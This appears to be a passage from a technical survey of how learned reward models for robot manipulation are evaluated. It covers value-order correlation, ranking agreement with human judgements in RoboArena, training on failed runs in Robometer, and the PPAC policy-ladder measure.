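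To see how common this is, they simulated a mobile robot, a car among traffic and an arm serving drinks. Across 1,000 combinations of user and scene for each, the average correlation between alignment and the reward collected was only 0.41 to 0.45. The rewards collected in two different scenes had a correlation of 0.44 for the mobile robot and 0.48 for the car, but 0.80 for the arm. The estimates were random weights, not learned ones, so the correlations may differ for estimates that are already good. But they also proved that an alignment below 1 places no limit on how much reward the user could lose.

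### Whether a reward ranks real rollouts as people do

General-purpose reward models for real robots take video and a written instruction as input, and there is usually no true reward to compare them with. Researchers often report value-order correlation (VOC) instead. They run the model on a video of a successful demonstration and correlate its score for each frame with the frame's position in time, since a good model's score should rise as the task advances. However, a model that only tracked elapsed time would also get a perfect VOC, as would one whose score keeps rising while the robot knocks something over.

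*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with people's judgements of real robots, using RoboArena's recordings and its evaluators' scores from 0 to 100. The first, Robo-Dopamine, also judged progress in PRM-as-a-Judge. The second, GVL, uses a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score the frames. The third, ReWiND, learns from successful demonstrations and from artificial failures made by altering them. For each pair of rollouts with different human scores, the researchers checked whether each model's total reward ranked the two in the same order as the human scores.

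The three models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to 52% to 62% for using tools, little better than guessing. The reward curves showed that the models were rewarding mistakes. In a video from the researchers' own robot, two arms lift a lid and hit a bowl they were instructed to avoid, yet all three models gave high rewards. In another, nuts spill beside a plate while the scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising.

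These percentages measure progress more than quality. RoboArena's scores reflect how far a policy got, and the comparison leaves out pairs with equal scores, where the policies could differ only in how they executed the task. Adding up scores over frames may also distort the ranking. If a model scores each frame from 0 to 1 by progress so far, a robot that gets halfway and stalls for 200 frames totals at least 100, while one that advances steadily and finishes in 60 frames totals about 30.

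Tian and colleagues attribute the errors to a shortage of failures in the training data. To test this, they gave GVL examples of failure before it scored a rollout. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding images from videos of the failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where the mistakes were obvious, such as grabbing the wrong object. Subtler errors required examples with a reward for every moment, which raised accuracy by about 10% on tool use and pouring. They obtained those rewards by sampling ten versions from GVL and keeping one that agreed with the human preference. These preferences came from the same tasks they tested the model on, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

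They reject the explanation that the models lack senses such as touch, because people can judge the behaviour without feeling the forces. But RoboArena's evaluators ran the robots themselves and could see and hear more than the cameras recorded, so missing views and missing failures could both contribute.

Newer labels separate quality from progress more clearly. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) scores each rollout on five dimensions, one of which covers smooth actions, reversals and repeated opening and closing of the gripper. *RoboGrade* (2026) subtracts points for harm, retries and failures that the robot can't recover from. A researcher could use either to find pairs of rollouts with equal progress but unequal quality, then check how often a reward model scores the better one higher.

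### Training on failed runs

Failed runs are hard to use for training because nobody knows what number to give each frame. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, avoid the problem by comparing whole videos. Their model, Robometer, learns frame-by-frame progress from successful demonstrations and also learns to pick the better of two videos. The worse video may show a failed attempt, a different task, or a successful run that the program has partly rewound. They tested versions of the model on robots and scenes that it had not seen in training:

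| Training signal | VOC | Ranking agreement (Kendall's τ) | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. Without ties, a τ of 0.31 means 65.5% of pairs are ranked correctly, and 0.64 means 82%. VOC barely changed while the ranking improved greatly, which is strong evidence that VOC is a poor measure of how well a reward function tells good runs from bad ones.

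The test ranks failed, suboptimal and successful runs, so it covers some aspects of quality. In one example, Robometer's score falls when a robot drops a marker just before reaching the pen holder, whereas RoboReward's stays high. But Robometer samples only eight frames from each video, or about one every three seconds in a 20-second rollout. This is enough to catch some dropped objects but not shaking.

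In two simulated tasks, the versions of Robometer that ranked rollouts better also trained policies faster. But success in training is weak evidence that a reward is accurate. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that a reward can be useful without measuring progress faithfully. In Luo's wrong-drawer experiment, for example, training with Robometer raised both the success rate and the number of times the robot opened the wrong drawer.

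Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, reviewed 114 such methods and built a test from 1,117 videos of real robots. They found that frame-by-frame scores track a run's progress more closely than they track whether the required conditions hold. None of the models signalled when they lacked the camera view needed to decide.

### A ladder of policies

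Ranking tests need rollouts of known quality, and human rankings are expensive. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, generate the ranking automatically. Their measure, PPAC, starts from pairs of preferred and rejected rollouts. A program trains one policy to imitate the rejected rollouts and estimates from the preferred ones how valuable each action is to an expert. It then improves the policy in small steps:

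$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\; e^{\hat A_k(s,a)/\alpha}$$

where $\hat A_k$ is the estimated advantage of an action over the policy's average choice and $\alpha$ controls the size of the step. This produces a ladder of policies from bad to expert. The program runs each policy from the same starting states, ranks the policies by their return under the candidate reward, and correlates that ranking with their order on the ladder. A perfect match scores 1.

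The researchers tested PPAC on HalfCheetah with altered rewards. The true reward and a shaped version both scored 0.99. Adding a small bonus for keeping the body at a certain height lowered the score to 0.75, a large bonus lowered it to 0.52, and random rewards scored −0.93. A simpler measure that only compares preferred with rejected rollouts gave the first four rewards a perfect score of 1. STARC, a successor to EPIC and DARD, measured the shaped reward as further from the true reward than the one with the small bonus, although in theory shaping should make no difference.

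PPAC can therefore detect a side goal that competes with the task, but it may not detect that a reward omits smoothness. If every policy on the ladder is smoother and more successful than the one below it, a reward for success alone ranks them perfectly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score validates a reward only for situations the rollouts cover. They also assume that all the preferred rollouts come from one expert policy. This rarely holds in preference learning, where the better of two early clips may show an arm that moves erratically and only gets closer to the drawer.

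A researcher could use a simulator to test a learned reward on smoothness alone. They would replay a successful drawer opening with tremors of 1, 2, 3 and 4 mm and keep the versions that still open the drawer in the same time. If people prefer the steadier version in each pair, the total reward should fall with each increase in tremor. If it stays flat, the reward hasn't learned that preference, however accurate it is on other pairs.
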